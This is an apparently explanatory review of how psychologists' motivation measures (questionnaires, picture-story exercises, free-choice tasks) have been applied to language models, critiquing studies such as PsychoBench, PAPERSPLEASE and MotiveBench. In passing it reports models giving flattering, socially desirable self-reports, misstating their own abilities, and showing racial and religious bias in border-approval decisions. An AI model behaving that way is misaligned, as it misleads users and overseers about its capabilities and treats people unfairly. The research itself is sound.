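# Measuring motivation and goal-directedness in language models with psychological frameworks

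## What do psychologists mean by motivation, and how do they measure it?

Motivation is what starts, directs and sustains behaviour towards a goal. Psychologists use it to explain why two people with the same skills can behave differently at school or at work. Nobody can observe a motive directly, so every study needs an operationalisation, a procedure that turns the construct into a number. That number may be a questionnaire score, a count of themes in a story or the seconds someone spends on a puzzle. Researchers have begun to apply these procedures to large language models.

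Describing a language model as motivated does not imply that it experiences anything. A model may write that it enjoys a puzzle, which is a self-report. It may also keep working on the puzzle when it could stop, which is behaviour. The numbers it computes internally may or may not contain anything that matches the self-report. Evidence on one of these points does not settle the others.

### Direction, intensity and persistence

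*Work Motivation* (2024), a text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), splits motivated behaviour into three aspects. Direction is where a person decides to put effort or resources, intensity is how much effort and attention they give, and persistence is how long they keep giving it. A student may choose chemistry over football and study hard, but give up after ten minutes. A single "motivation score" would hide the difference between that student's high intensity and low persistence.

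Some psychologists object that effort and persistence are effects of motivation rather than motivation itself. *A meta-theoretical framework for organizing and integrating theory and research on motivation* takes this view and reserves the word "motivation" for something narrower, close to desire or willingness. The objection matters in practice, since people also persist out of habit or because they have not noticed that they may stop.

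Motivation is also distinct from ability. *Beyond job security and money*, a study of government doctors in India, quotes a definition by Hitt and colleagues that includes only the direction, intensity and persistence "not due to ability or to environmental demands". A student who fails an exam may be lazy, or may have worked hard and found the material too difficult. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) apply the distinction to AI, arguing that a model's performance on a task probably reveals more about its capabilities than about how fully it uses them.

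Motivation is harder to distinguish from emotion. A person can feel sad without pursuing anything, or run a dull errand without feeling much, but some theories include feeling in the definition of a motive. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, describe the need for achievement as a capacity for gaining pleasure from mastering challenging tasks. Anyone who applies that construct to a language model must either drop the pleasure, which changes the construct, or find something in the model that serves the same function.

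Personality traits describe how a person typically behaves, while motives describe what the person wants. Two equally outgoing people may go to a party for different reasons, one to make friends and the other to gain influence. *Traits and Motives* (Winter et al., 1998) reviews research on both and concludes that they are fundamentally different elements of personality.

### Needs, self-determination and self-efficacy

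The American psychologist Henry Murray catalogued human needs in *Explorations in Personality* (1938). David McClelland and his colleagues later focused on the needs for achievement, affiliation (close, friendly relationships) and power (having an impact on others). In their tradition, the need for achievement is a recurring concern with meeting or surpassing a standard of excellence.

McClelland doubted that people have good access to their own motives, so his school distinguishes two kinds. An implicit motive is a recurring concern that a psychologist infers from the stories a person writes. An explicit motive is one that people ascribe to themselves when asked. Scores on the two kinds of measure are only weakly related. Köllner and Schultheiss pooled 56 independent samples with 6,151 people and found an average correlation of 0.130, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation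 was 0.139 for achievement (about 2% of shared variance), 0.116 for affiliation, and 0.038 for power, which is indistinguishable from zero.

McClelland's explanation was that two separate systems govern behaviour, one driven by affect and the other made up of the values, beliefs and goals in a person's self-image. However, a few studies have found substantial correlations between the two kinds of measure, and some researchers conclude from them that motives are not generally hidden from introspection. Format could also account for part of the difference in results, since one instrument involves coding free prose about a picture and the other involves adding up answers to fixed statements.

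Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory starts from people's reasons for doing an activity. *Self-Determination Theory and the Facilitation of Intrinsic Motivation, Social Development, and Well-Being* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) defines intrinsic motivation as doing something for the satisfaction of the activity itself, and extrinsic motivation as doing it for a separable outcome, such as pay, praise or avoiding punishment. The paper proposes three innate psychological needs: competence (being effective), autonomy (being the origin of one's own actions) and relatedness (being connected to others). Extrinsic motivation can be more or less autonomous. For example, if one pupil does homework because it serves a chosen career and another does it because a parent insists, both are extrinsically motivated, but only the first endorses the reason.

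Self-efficacy, a concept Albert Bandura introduced in 1977, is the belief that one can manage a task or a difficulty. Bandura distinguished it from the expectation that success would bring a benefit. For example, a smoker may be sure that quitting would improve his health and still doubt that he can quit. Psychologists usually measure self-efficacy by asking people to rate, often from 0 to 100, how certain they are that they can do a series of increasingly hard things. The belief can be wrong, so these ratings cannot replace a test of ability, and they do not measure desire. Ryan and Deci report that people who act for reasons of their own show more interest and persistence than people under external control, even when both feel equally capable.

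### The instruments

Questionnaires are the cheapest instrument. Respondents accept or reject statements about themselves, or rate them on a scale, and the researcher adds up the answers. The widely used Personality Research Form, for example, has separate scales for achievement, affiliation and dominance that go back to Murray's list. Questionnaires have an obvious weakness, which is that respondents can see what a statement is about and may answer as they would like to be or think they ought to be. Even when they answer honestly, they can report only the motives they know they have.

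The picture-story exercise tries to get round this. In *The implicit power motive predicts decisions in line with perceived instrumentality*, participants looked at each of six ambiguous scenes for ten seconds and then had two to four minutes to write an imaginative story about who the people are, what they think, feel and want, what led up to the scene and what happens next. Trained scorers then count the passages that express each motive. Johannßen and Biemann (2020), in *Social Media Unrest Prediction during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, estimate that this takes about 20 hours of training per scorer and up to 50 hours of coding per 100 participants, which is one reason they trained a neural network to do the scoring.

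The stories also depend heavily on the pictures. For *Assessment of Implicit Motives With a Research Version of the TAT*, Schultheiss and Brunstein (2001) collected stories from 428 students at German universities. The TAT is the Thematic Apperception Test, the clinical test that this exercise developed from. Only two of the six pictures, women in a laboratory and a pair of trapeze artists, drew achievement imagery from more than half the writers. For the picture of an architect at his desk, students mostly wrote about him missing his family, because a framed photograph stands on the desk. Students who wrote in a group scored higher on affiliation than students who wrote alone. Longer stories contained more scorable passages, so the researchers had to correct for length.

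Deci's 1971 free-choice experiment measured motivation by what people did rather than what they said. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes the procedure. Twenty-four participants worked on spatial puzzles in three sessions on different days. In the middle of each session, the experimenter made an excuse to leave the room for eight minutes and told participants to do as they liked. The room had magazines and more puzzles, and a hidden observer timed how long they kept working on the puzzles. In the second session, one group earned $1 for each puzzle it solved, while the other was told nothing about money. In the third session, nobody was paid. The group that had earned money spent much less of its free time on the puzzles than in the first session, while the unpaid group's time fell by less. Deci concluded that the payment had undermined an interest that was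 already there.

Even Ryan and colleagues, who belong to the tradition that Deci founded, call his result only marginally significant and doubt that a journal would publish it today. But his method, the free-choice measure, lasted. Researchers using it infer motivation from what people choose to do when nothing is required or offered. Later experiments gave the finding firmer support. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies. Rewards for taking part in an activity lowered later free-choice time by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for completing it by 0.36 and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. These effects are moderate, and the theory's founders wrote the analysis partly to rebut a rival meta-analysis that called the effect a myth. Unlike money, praise did not reduce participants' interest in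 another of Deci's 1971 experiments. He explained this by saying that praise informs people of their competence without seeming to control them.

Other behavioural tests measure when a person gives up. In a progressive-ratio task, each reward is the same size but takes more work to earn than the last, and the researcher records where the person stops. In the anagram persistence test, people try to make words from sets of letters, some of which have no solution. Everitt and colleagues list both among the human precedents for their own tests of models. Neither is a pure measure of motivation. Someone who quits an impossible anagram early may care little, or may have worked out sooner that it is impossible.

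### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated at another time, by another scorer or with another set of questions. It has construct validity if it captures the construct it is meant to measure. Psychologists look for three kinds of evidence of validity: agreement with other measures of the same construct (convergent), a lack of agreement with measures of different constructs (discriminant), and success in predicting behaviour (predictive).

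Schultheiss and Brunstein's achievement score had good reliability between scorers and good discriminant evidence, but it lacked convergent evidence. Agreement between scorers averaged 84%, and the score's correlations with five broad personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, all lay between −0.11 and 0.00. Its correlation with the questionnaire scale for achievement was only 0.06, lower than its correlation of 0.15 with the questionnaire scale for affiliation. Johannßen and Biemann report that critics call this mismatch weak reliability, though it is usually called a validity problem, because two scorers can agree perfectly on a score that doesn't measure what it is meant to.

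A score that correlates with nothing could be a distinct motive or noise, and only predictive evidence can show which. Schultheiss and Brunstein cite such evidence from a 1989 study by Biernat, in which people who scored high on both the story measure and the questionnaire performed best. For this reason, they treat the two as measuring different parts of personality and advise researchers to use both.

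### When the test-taker is a language model

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next piece of text. At that stage, it will continue an ambitious person's diary as readily as an idle person's. Developers then train it further, on sample conversations and ratings of its answers, until it responds as a helpful assistant. This post-training can shape what the model writes about itself. If it writes that it likes a challenge, the sentence may reflect a stable tendency in its behaviour, or only the way its developers trained it to talk. People who shade their questionnaire answers to please others have a private opinion that differs from what they report, but we can't assume that a model does. The picture-story exercise doesn't avoid this problem for models as it can for people, because a model produces both its stories and its questionnaire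 answers through the same process of text prediction.

Most models also produce text by sampling, which means drawing each next piece from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers. A thousand responses from one model are easy to collect, but they show only how much that model's output varies, while the correlations above describe differences between people. A comparison across models has few cases, and many of those models were trained on overlapping text. Small changes in the wording or in the order of the answer options can also change the result. Human scores shift with the picture and the setting too, but a psychologist can hold those constant and compare people under the same conditions. When only one model is tested, there are no others to compare it with, and the choice of wording may determine the score.

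Deci's design requires participants to remember the next day that they were paid for solving puzzles. A model ordinarily carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless someone puts the earlier text, or stored notes about it, back into the prompt. It also has no body, so it doesn't get hungry or physically tired. Progressive-ratio tasks work on people because each further step takes effort, but it is unclear what the equivalent is for a model writing another paragraph. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model that has to keep giving the same output can get stuck in a loop, which looks the same as persistence if one only counts attempts. The clause about "environmental demands" in Hitt's definition is also hard to apply to models, because nearly everything a model does responds to a demand in its prompt. Pursuing a given goal, one that the prompt states, is weak evidence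 of an own goal, one that the model would pursue without being told to.

Psychologists have published their questionnaires, scoring rules and classic experiments for decades, and a language model may have learned from all of them in its training text. Johannßen and Biemann trained a network on 167,200 short answers to a picture test, each labelled with its motive code, which the organisers of a public research competition had released. A language model may also be able to recite the scoring manual for a picture-story exercise, which people who take the exercise have usually never seen.

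## What do questionnaires and need-ranking tests measure in a language model?

Researchers can give a language model the same questionnaires people fill in, since the statements and answers are text. In *Who Is ChatGPT?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this with thirteen psychological scales, which they call PsychoBench. Three of the scales concern motivation, covering self-efficacy, optimism and the love of money. The five models in the study are long out of date, but newer studies still follow much the same steps.

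### From a human scale to a model's score

The General Self-Efficacy Scale has ten statements about coping with difficulties. Respondents rate each one from 1 to 4, so the total lies between 10 and 40. To test a model, Huang and colleagues put the scale's instructions, the meaning of each number and the statements into a prompt. The prompt also tells the model that it is a helpful assistant that can only reply with numbers, partly because models sometimes declined to discuss their own opinions and experiences. This makes an answer more likely, but it leaves the model no way to reply that a statement doesn't apply to it.

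The order of the statements can affect the answers, so the researchers shuffled them and ran each scale ten times. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's sampling is, to zero or nearly zero. Then they averaged the ten totals and tested whether the result differed significantly from published human scores.

The human average for self-efficacy comes from 19,120 people in 25 countries and regions, and its standard deviation of 5.3 reflects variation among those people. A model's standard deviation reflects only variation among its own runs, and a researcher can make a small difference statistically significant by adding runs.

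GPT-4 averaged 39.9 on self-efficacy, the smaller LLaMA-2 model 39.1, ChatGPT 38.5, text-davinci-003 37.5 and the larger LLaMA-2 model 30.4, while people averaged 29.6. On the optimism scale, which runs from 0 to 24, text-davinci-003 scored 24.0 in every run, GPT-4 averaged 16.2 and people averaged 14.7. On the part of the money scale about being driven by money, GPT-4 averaged 3.8 out of 5 and people averaged 3.3.

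The scores don't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the models are more motivated than people. Self-efficacy and optimism are beliefs, and someone can be sure of succeeding at a task without wanting to do it. Several scores are also at or near the top of the scale, where differences between models can't be measured. The smaller LLaMA-2 model scored almost nine points higher than the larger one, which is odd if the score reflects a realistic sense of what the model can do.

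Huang and colleagues also had ChatGPT answer in different roles. It scored 29.6 on self-efficacy as an ordinary person, exactly the human average, 39.8 as a hero and 40.0 as a psychopath. They count the role results as evidence that their scales are valid, because ChatGPT also gave more unsafe answers when it played a psychopath or a liar. But they compared those answers with scores for lying and dark personality traits, and ran no behavioural test for the three motivation scales. The drop to 29.6 probably doesn't mean that ChatGPT lost confidence. Its training text has many examples of how ordinary people describe themselves, and its default score may likewise reflect how a helpful assistant would describe itself.

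### A self-efficacy questionnaire written for models

In *Quantifying AI Psychology*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue that human motivation surveys are hard to apply to models because they presume agency and needs that models may lack. Their example is the Love of Money Scale, which PsychoBench also includes. The scale asks how important money is to the respondent, but a model usually has nothing to spend money on.

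They keep self-efficacy but redefine it as a model's confidence that it can handle users' requests. Their questionnaire has six statements, one for each type of request that models struggle with. One statement is that the model can process non-textual data, and another is that it can answer complex questions in fields such as medicine. The model rates its agreement from 0 to 100. These are ratings of ability, unlike the 0-to-100 ratings of motivation for a task that other researchers collect.

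Li and colleagues compared the ratings with behaviour on 930 open-ended requests of the same six types. One request asks about the emotions of people in a photo, which a text-only model cannot see. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B judged whether each reply matched the statement in the questionnaire, and the researchers settled disagreements. The table shows the results for two types of request, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. "Shown" is the share of replies that matched the claim of ability.

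| Model | Non-text data: rated | Non-text data: shown | Professional questions: rated | Professional questions: shown | Agreement between "can" and "cannot" versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| GLM-4 | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
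| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.26 | −0.01 |

Mistral 7B denied any ability to process non-text data, but in 65% of its replies to such requests it answered as if it could. GLM-4 claimed the ability, but when given such requests it mostly replied that it lacked it. On professional questions, all seven models rated themselves higher than their replies justified. Li and colleagues describe GPT-4's ratings as generally matching its replies, but the gap between the two on professional questions is one of the largest in the table.

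The last column shows how consistently the models answered when the researchers changed "can" to "cannot" in the statements. A model that had answered 80 should now answer 20. The column gives their agreement as a kappa coefficient, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. ChatGPT, Mistral 7B and an eighth model, Qwen-Turbo (−0.08), were at chance. Their ratings can't measure confidence, because they change with the grammar of the statement. Five models passed the check, but a model can pass and still contradict its own behaviour, as GLM-4 did.

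This study tests whether a model's description of its limits agrees with how it handles requests. It did not measure success, so a reply could count as confident even if the model had made everything in it up. The study therefore leaves open whether models with higher stated self-efficacy do better on hard tasks, and whether raising that confidence, as people try to do by adding encouragement to a prompt, would change the result. Some of the statements the models rated are also facts about the software. A model may rate its access to live information at 0 because its developers trained it to say so, which has little to do with doubting its ability to cope.

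### Whose needs, and whose motives?

*PAPERSPLEASE* (Myung, Park and colleagues, 2025) puts models in the role of a border inspector in a fictional country that has just ended a war. The model reads a plea from someone with incomplete documents and decides whether to approve entry, deny it or order an arrest. The prompt allows a few exceptions on moral grounds but warns of severe consequences if anyone finds out.

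Each plea expresses one of three kinds of need from a theory that Clayton Alderfer published in 1969. Existence needs concern survival and safety (a villager flees a drought), relatedness needs concern ties to other people (someone hopes to find a lost mentor), and growth needs concern personal development (a programmer wants to present software at a conference). The table shows how many of the 100 pleas of each kind the models approved.

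| Model | Existence | Relatedness | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 99 | 47 | 74 |
| Qwen3 14B | 89 | 53 | 63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 83 | 11 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 91 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41 | 11 | 43 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a second test, the models had to admit one of three applicants, each with a different kind of need. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had turned everyone away in the first test, mostly chose the applicant with an existence need, as did GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3. Llama 4 Maverick spread its choices fairly evenly, although it had approved over seven times as many existence pleas as relatedness pleas when it judged them one at a time. So a model's apparent ranking of needs can depend on how the researcher asks.

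Myung and colleagues call their benchmark a test of motivational values, but the needs it describes belong to the applicants, so the tables don't show what each model wants. Similarly, a nurse who treats a bleeding patient before one with a sprained ankle is ranking the patients' needs, not her own. Alderfer's theory is about which of their own needs drive people, and it doesn't predict which strangers they would help. The study also compares the models with the theory rather than with decisions by human inspectors, and the researchers leave measuring human priorities to future work.

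The benchmark is more useful as a test of how a model treats people. Adding a line about the applicant's race, religion or gender changed approval rates. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, approved applicants less often when the prompt described them as Black, Asian or Hindu.

In *MOTIVEBENCH*, Yong, Lian and colleagues (2025) test whether models can work out people's motives. They wrote 200 scenarios with the help of language models and attached three multiple-choice questions to each. One question gives the person's behaviour and asks for the motive, another gives the motive and asks for the behaviour, and the third asks for both. In one scenario, an astrophysicist who is due to speak at a prestigious conference gives up her evenings to prepare and seems unusually tense. The right answer, meaning the one most people would pick, is that she worries about falling short of the audience's standards.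 Five people answered each question, and their answers agreed with the prepared key 93% of the time before final corrections.

GPT-4o scored highest of the 29 models, at about 81%. Averaged over ten of the stronger models, scores were lowest for motives of love and belonging (68%) and highest for physiological needs (79%). Yong and colleagues also found that GPT-4o tends to expect people to be idealistic. In a scenario about a country singer who spends time with barbecue cooks across Texas, it predicted a charity concert, while the human answer was that she would write a song about the experience.

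The models' rankings on this test had an average correlation of 0.82 with their rankings on general skills such as coding and mathematics. Yong and colleagues take this as a sign that their test adds something new. I'd expect a lower correlation if the test measured something distinct, since at 0.82 the rankings share about two-thirds of their variance.

A high score on MotiveBench shows knowledge about motives, which is different from having them. A detective can work out that a murderer acted out of jealousy without being jealous. We rarely confuse the two in people because we can also see how they behave. The confusion is easier with a language model, because its answers about fictional people and about itself both come from text prediction. If it knows how ambitious people talk, it can fill in a questionnaire on ambition as they would. The reverse is also possible. A chess program chooses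 its moves in order to win, but it couldn't answer questions about why people like winning.

### Flattering answers and changed wording

A model that can tell which answers look good can choose those answers, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. Some questionnaires include a scale to detect it. The one in PsychoBench has 21 questions, such as whether all of the respondent's habits are good and desirable. GPT-4 scored 18.0 on it, while the human averages were about 7. A person with that score is probably making themselves look better than they are, but the score is harder to interpret for a model because it has no everyday bad habits to hide.

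Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured the effect directly. They had nine models answer a personality questionnaire as each of 50 invented characters, once with instructions to answer honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. For each trait, they calculated the effect size by dividing the average shift between the two conditions by the standard deviation of the shifts across characters. With ordinary rating scales, the effect sizes were consistently large.

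To reduce the effect, they gave the model pairs of about equally desirable statements on different traits and asked which fits better. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated every statement for social desirability from 1 to 9, and the ratings within a pair never differed by more than 0.18. The effect shrank substantially, and the scores still largely recovered the characters' intended personalities, though how well the method worked varied between models.

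The same method could help with motivation scales, for instance by pairing a statement about solving hard problems with an equally attractive one about being kind. However, the measure captures how far a model shifts its answers on request. A model that already flatters its character under the "honest" instruction has less room to shift, so it could look less biased than it is. The models also answered as assigned characters, so the results don't show how much a model flatters itself without an assigned role.

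Models also differ in their biases when they stand in for survey respondents. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) compares their answers with those of Americans in a 2020 election survey. On sensitive questions, such as whether to admit refugees, Llama 8B mostly chose the socially desirable option. Llama 70B often favoured both extremes, while people more often chose the moderate answer.

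Prompt wording can affect a model's questionnaire scores as much as its bias toward socially desirable answers. Huang and colleagues gave ChatGPT a personality questionnaire with six versions of their prompt and concluded that the choice made no significant difference, but its openness score ranged from 3.85 to 4.62 on a five-point scale. The human average was 3.9, with a standard deviation of 0.7, so ChatGPT scored anywhere from about average to a full standard deviation above, depending on the prompt. The researchers didn't repeat the check for the motivation scales.

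### From answers to behaviour

A questionnaire is most useful if its scores predict what the respondent does. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) tested this with a personality questionnaire and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which covers self-control and goal-directed behaviour. It first compared six models before and after post-training. Post-training raised self-regulation scores and cut the variability of answers by 45% for self-regulation and 40% for personality. Afterwards, high self-regulation also went with high conscientiousness and low neuroticism, as it does in people, so the questionnaires seemed to work, judging by the answers alone.

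The researchers then gave twelve post-trained models tasks adapted from psychology. The models decided how many cards to turn over in a gambling game, linked the names of social groups with good or bad words, and rated their confidence in factual answers. The researchers also tested whether the models would give in when a user disagreed with their answers to moral dilemmas. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and task behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

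When the researchers told models to be agreeable, their self-rated agreeableness rose sharply, but they gave in to users about as often as before. In PsychoBench, ChatGPT's behaviour did change with its role, but playing a psychopath practically requires unsafe answers, so the role dictated both the score and the behaviour. An instruction to be agreeable is a better test of whether the trait carries over to behaviour, because it doesn't mention changing one's mind on a moral dilemma.

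These results don't rule out that self-reports could predict behaviour. Some larger models did better than others. For Qwen3 235B, 82% of the links ran in the same direction as in humans, compared with 68% for GPT-4o and 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although only the Qwen result was clearly above chance. Han and colleagues also looked for links within each model, across runs with different prompts and temperatures, while psychologists usually look for them across people. If a model's answers hardly vary between runs, they can predict little about how its behaviour varies. Models that rate themselves higher on self-regulation might still show more of it than other models do. None of the tasks measured effort or persistence, which matter most for motivation.

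Researchers disagree about what the scores mean. Some treat them as artefacts of the training data and the prompt, and others as signs of stable patterns that the model has learned. Okada and colleagues defend adapted questionnaires as measures of how a model tends to respond to standardised prompts, without claiming that a human-like disposition produces those responses.

That reading is hard to fault, but it removes most of the questionnaire's appeal. If the score of 39.9 describes only how GPT-4 fills in a self-efficacy scale, we can't use it to predict whether GPT-4 will keep trying when a task gets difficult. Li and colleagues' approach seems more promising to me because they ask about requests that models actually receive and then check the replies, which can show that a model's self-description is wrong.

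## Can a need for achievement be measured in a language model?

The picture-story exercise is the traditional alternative to questionnaires for measuring motives. Language models can easily write the stories, and software can now score them, but nobody appears to have published a study that scores a model's stories for the need for achievement. The closest studies gave models a famous picture test but used it to measure something else.

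### From a picture to a score

For the picture-story exercise, researchers first have to choose the pictures. Schultheiss and Pang (2007), in *Measuring implicit motives*, compare two pictures of a boxer. If he is punching an opponent, nearly everyone writes about a fight, so the stories reveal little about the writers. If he is staring into space, one person may write about a knockout and another about the boxer's plans for an evening with his girlfriend. A single story has less than a 40% chance of containing any scorable imagery, so they recommend using at least five pictures. They also advise researchers to take each picture away before the writing starts, so that people don't just describe it, and not to call the exercise a test, because the pressure of being tested can make the scores invalid. These last two precautions don't carry over well to a model. It normally has the picture in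 its input the whole time it writes, and it may recognise the exercise from the instructions, whatever the researcher calls it.

McClelland and his colleagues developed the scoring rules for achievement by experiment. They aroused the motive in one group of people, left another group in a neutral state, and built the rules from the differences between the two sets of stories. David Winter later combined the rules for achievement, power and affiliation into one shorter system. As Schultheiss and Brunstein summarise it, a scorer looks for these signs of each motive:

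- Achievement: praise for a performance, winning or competing, disappointment about failure, and a unique accomplishment.
- Power: forceful action, control, influence or help, and attempts to impress people or stir their emotions.
- Affiliation: warm feelings towards others, sadness about separation, time spent together and caring acts.

The table applies these rules to a short invented story about two women in a laboratory.

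| Sentence | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. Weiss and her student Clara are working late in the laboratory. | None | Long hours alone don't imply a standard of excellence |
| Clara wants to be the first person to isolate the compound. | Achievement | Unique accomplishment |
| Dr. Weiss takes the flask out of her hands and orders her to start again. | Power | Control over another person |
| The second attempt fails too, and Clara is bitterly disappointed. | Achievement | Disappointment about failure |
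| On the way home she calls an old friend, whom she has missed all year. | Affiliation | Sadness about separation |
| It is raining when she gets off the tram, and half of the street lamps are broken. | None | No motive |

The scorer adds up the images across all of a person's stories and corrects for length. Someone with 3 achievement images in 250 words has 3 ÷ 250 × 1,000 = 12 images per 1,000 words, while someone with 5 images in 600 words has only 8.3. The invented story has 2 images in 80 words, or 25 per 1,000, compared with about 3.7 for Schultheiss and Brunstein's students, who averaged 1.96 achievement images in 526 words. But a single extra image in an 80-word story adds 12.5 to the score, so the high score means very little.

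The correction also assumes that the number of achievement images increases in proportion to story length. If every story contained two, a 200-word story would score 10 and an 800-word story 2.5. Schultheiss and Pang therefore advise researchers to check whether the corrected scores correlate with story length. If the correlation is stronger than 0.15 in either direction, they recommend using regression instead, which compares each score with the one expected for a text of that length. Models differ a lot in how much they write, so a model that writes longer stories could get a lower achievement score just because it includes more unrelated detail.

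### Reliability in people and in models

In *The reliability of a Picture Story Exercise measure of implicit motives*, Schultheiss, Liening and Schad (2008) had 90 students write about the same eight pictures twice, two weeks apart. For achievement, the two scorers' results correlated at 0.70 in the first session and 0.77 in the second, but the students' scores in the two sessions correlated at only 0.37. Scores from different pictures hardly agreed. Cronbach's alpha, which measures that agreement and is close to 1 for a consistent test, was −0.02 in the first session and 0.26 in the second.

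Critics have argued that a test this inconsistent can't predict anything. John Atkinson, who worked with McClelland on the original scoring, replied that writing about a motive satisfies it for a while, so the motive drops out of the next story. A later analysis of a large sample found no sign of this. Schultheiss and colleagues think that people respond to particular situations. One person may see a chance to excel in a bicycle race and another in a laboratory, and each will tend to do so again two weeks later. Their data modestly support this. The correlation between a person's pattern of achievement scores across the eight pictures in the first session and in the second averaged 0.24.

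A model would probably do better on some of these checks for uninteresting reasons. If it writes each story in a new conversation, an earlier story can't have already satisfied the need. At a low temperature, it may write nearly the same story each time, which would make the repeat correlation very high without making the score more meaningful. A more useful check is whether models that score high on one set of pictures also score high on another.

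### Automatic coders

An experienced scorer needs two to five minutes per story, so scoring 10,000 stories from language models would take about 330 to 830 hours. Software can do this scoring instead. In *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'*, Nilsson and colleagues (2025) used 85,028 sentences from picture stories to train software to detect the three motives. For people whose stories were not used in training, the intraclass correlation between the software's scores and experts' scores was 0.85 for achievement, 0.87 for power and 0.89 for affiliation, where 1 means identical scores. The software's scores also reproduced the results of two classic experiments that had aroused people's motives.

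The title's claim about human accuracy rests partly on a comparison with earlier studies, in which pairs of human scorers averaged 0.81 for achievement. That average comes from only two studies, according to the *Supplemental Material for Automatic Implicit Motives Codings*. A second test provides better evidence. Three new coders rescored sentences on which the software and the original experts strongly disagreed, and they agreed with the software in 85% of cases.

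Agreement depends on how much text goes into a score. A version with extra training reached 0.88 for achievement when it scored each person's writing as a whole, but 0.70 for single sentences. For one picture, a couple by a river, a version without the extra training fell to 0.19, probably because almost nobody writes about achievement in response to it, which leaves little for the scorers to agree on. Some sentences are also hard for people to score. For example, one describes an election as a duel between the top two candidates. A new coder scored it as power, while another scored it as both power and achievement.

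*Automatically Coding Implicit Motives in Picture Story Exercises* describes another coder and reports that it is about as accurate as experts on both original and translated stories. Researchers have also started to use such software in other projects. *Who We Are, Where We Are* (2026), for example, applies Nilsson and colleagues' coder to the language of people in a mental health study.

All of these accuracy figures come from text written by people. Stories written by models may contain patterns that cause scoring errors, such as always ending with a lesson about perseverance. Before anyone relies on the scores, experts should code a few hundred of the models' stories by hand, mixed with stories by people, without knowing which ones a model wrote.

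### The Thematic Apperception Test on models

Henry Murray and Christiana Morgan introduced the Thematic Apperception Test, the forerunner of the picture-story exercise, in the 1930s. In *AI Through the Human Lens*, Kundu and Goswami (2025) gave 30 of the test's 31 pictures to GPT-4o and QvQ 72B. They scored the models' stories on the Social Cognition and Object Relations Scale, which covers how a writer understands people and relationships. Its eight dimensions include how complex the characters are, how well the story explains their behaviour, and how they handle aggression.

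GPT-4o mostly scored 4 or 5 on complexity, and QvQ mostly scored 4. On aggression, QvQ scored 4 for nearly every picture, while GPT-4o scored 1 on one of them. Kundu and Goswami report ranges instead of averages and don't report how well the raters agreed, so the difference between the models could be noise. They also describe the scale as running from 1 to 5, although it has seven points and they report a score of 6. Another model then wrote a "psychological report" on the results, but this report adds no evidence about either model.

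Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026), in *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, used the same scale in a more careful study. They showed seven pictures to 15 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote three stories per picture for each of three versions of the instructions, with a new conversation for each story. This produced 63 stories per model and 945 in total.

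Four models then rated all the stories. The researchers had chosen them by testing candidate raters on 90 expert-rated stories from the scale's scoring guide. The four models' ratings differed from the experts' by about 0.6 points on average, and their rank correlations with the experts' ratings were between 0.60 and 0.68. Dzega and colleagues call this highly consistent, but even a correlation of 0.68 leaves more than half of the variance in the rankings unexplained. The correlations may also be lower on new stories, because the researchers calculated them on the same stories they used to pick the raters.

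On average, the models scored between 6.23 and 6.36 out of 7 for explaining behaviour, complex characters and a coherent identity. They scored lowest, between 4.92 and 5.54, on aggression, self-esteem and moral standards. Training may have taught them to avoid hostile content, or they may be worse at writing about inner conflict; the results fit either explanation. GPT-5 had the highest overall score at 6.7, and Llama 3.2 90B the lowest at 5.1. GPT-5 was also one of the four raters, and all four rated their own stories.

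The researchers conclude that newer and larger models consistently score higher within each family, but their figures include exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 6.0, for example, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 6.2. The general trend still suggests that the scale partly measures writing skill. In people, two of its dimensions correlate with intelligence test scores.

Neither study measured the need for achievement. A story about two sisters who slowly forgive each other could get top scores for complexity and emotional investment without containing any achievement imagery. A flat story about a runner who wants to break a record would score for achievement but do badly on most of the eight dimensions. Anyone who has the 945 stories could still run an automatic motive coder on them.

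Two other studies come close to measuring a need for achievement. In *Style over Story* (2025), models choose from lists of constraints for a story, and one option is a protagonist driven by achievement but torn between ambition and fear of failure. This could show which characters a model prefers to write about, but the motives are explicit in the options, so it loses the main advantage of the picture-story method. *LLM Agents in Interaction* (2024) has models with assigned personalities write 800-word personal stories, then counts how often they use different types of words. It tests whether the writing fits the assigned personality, not whether it reveals a motive that nobody assigned.

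### What a sound study would need

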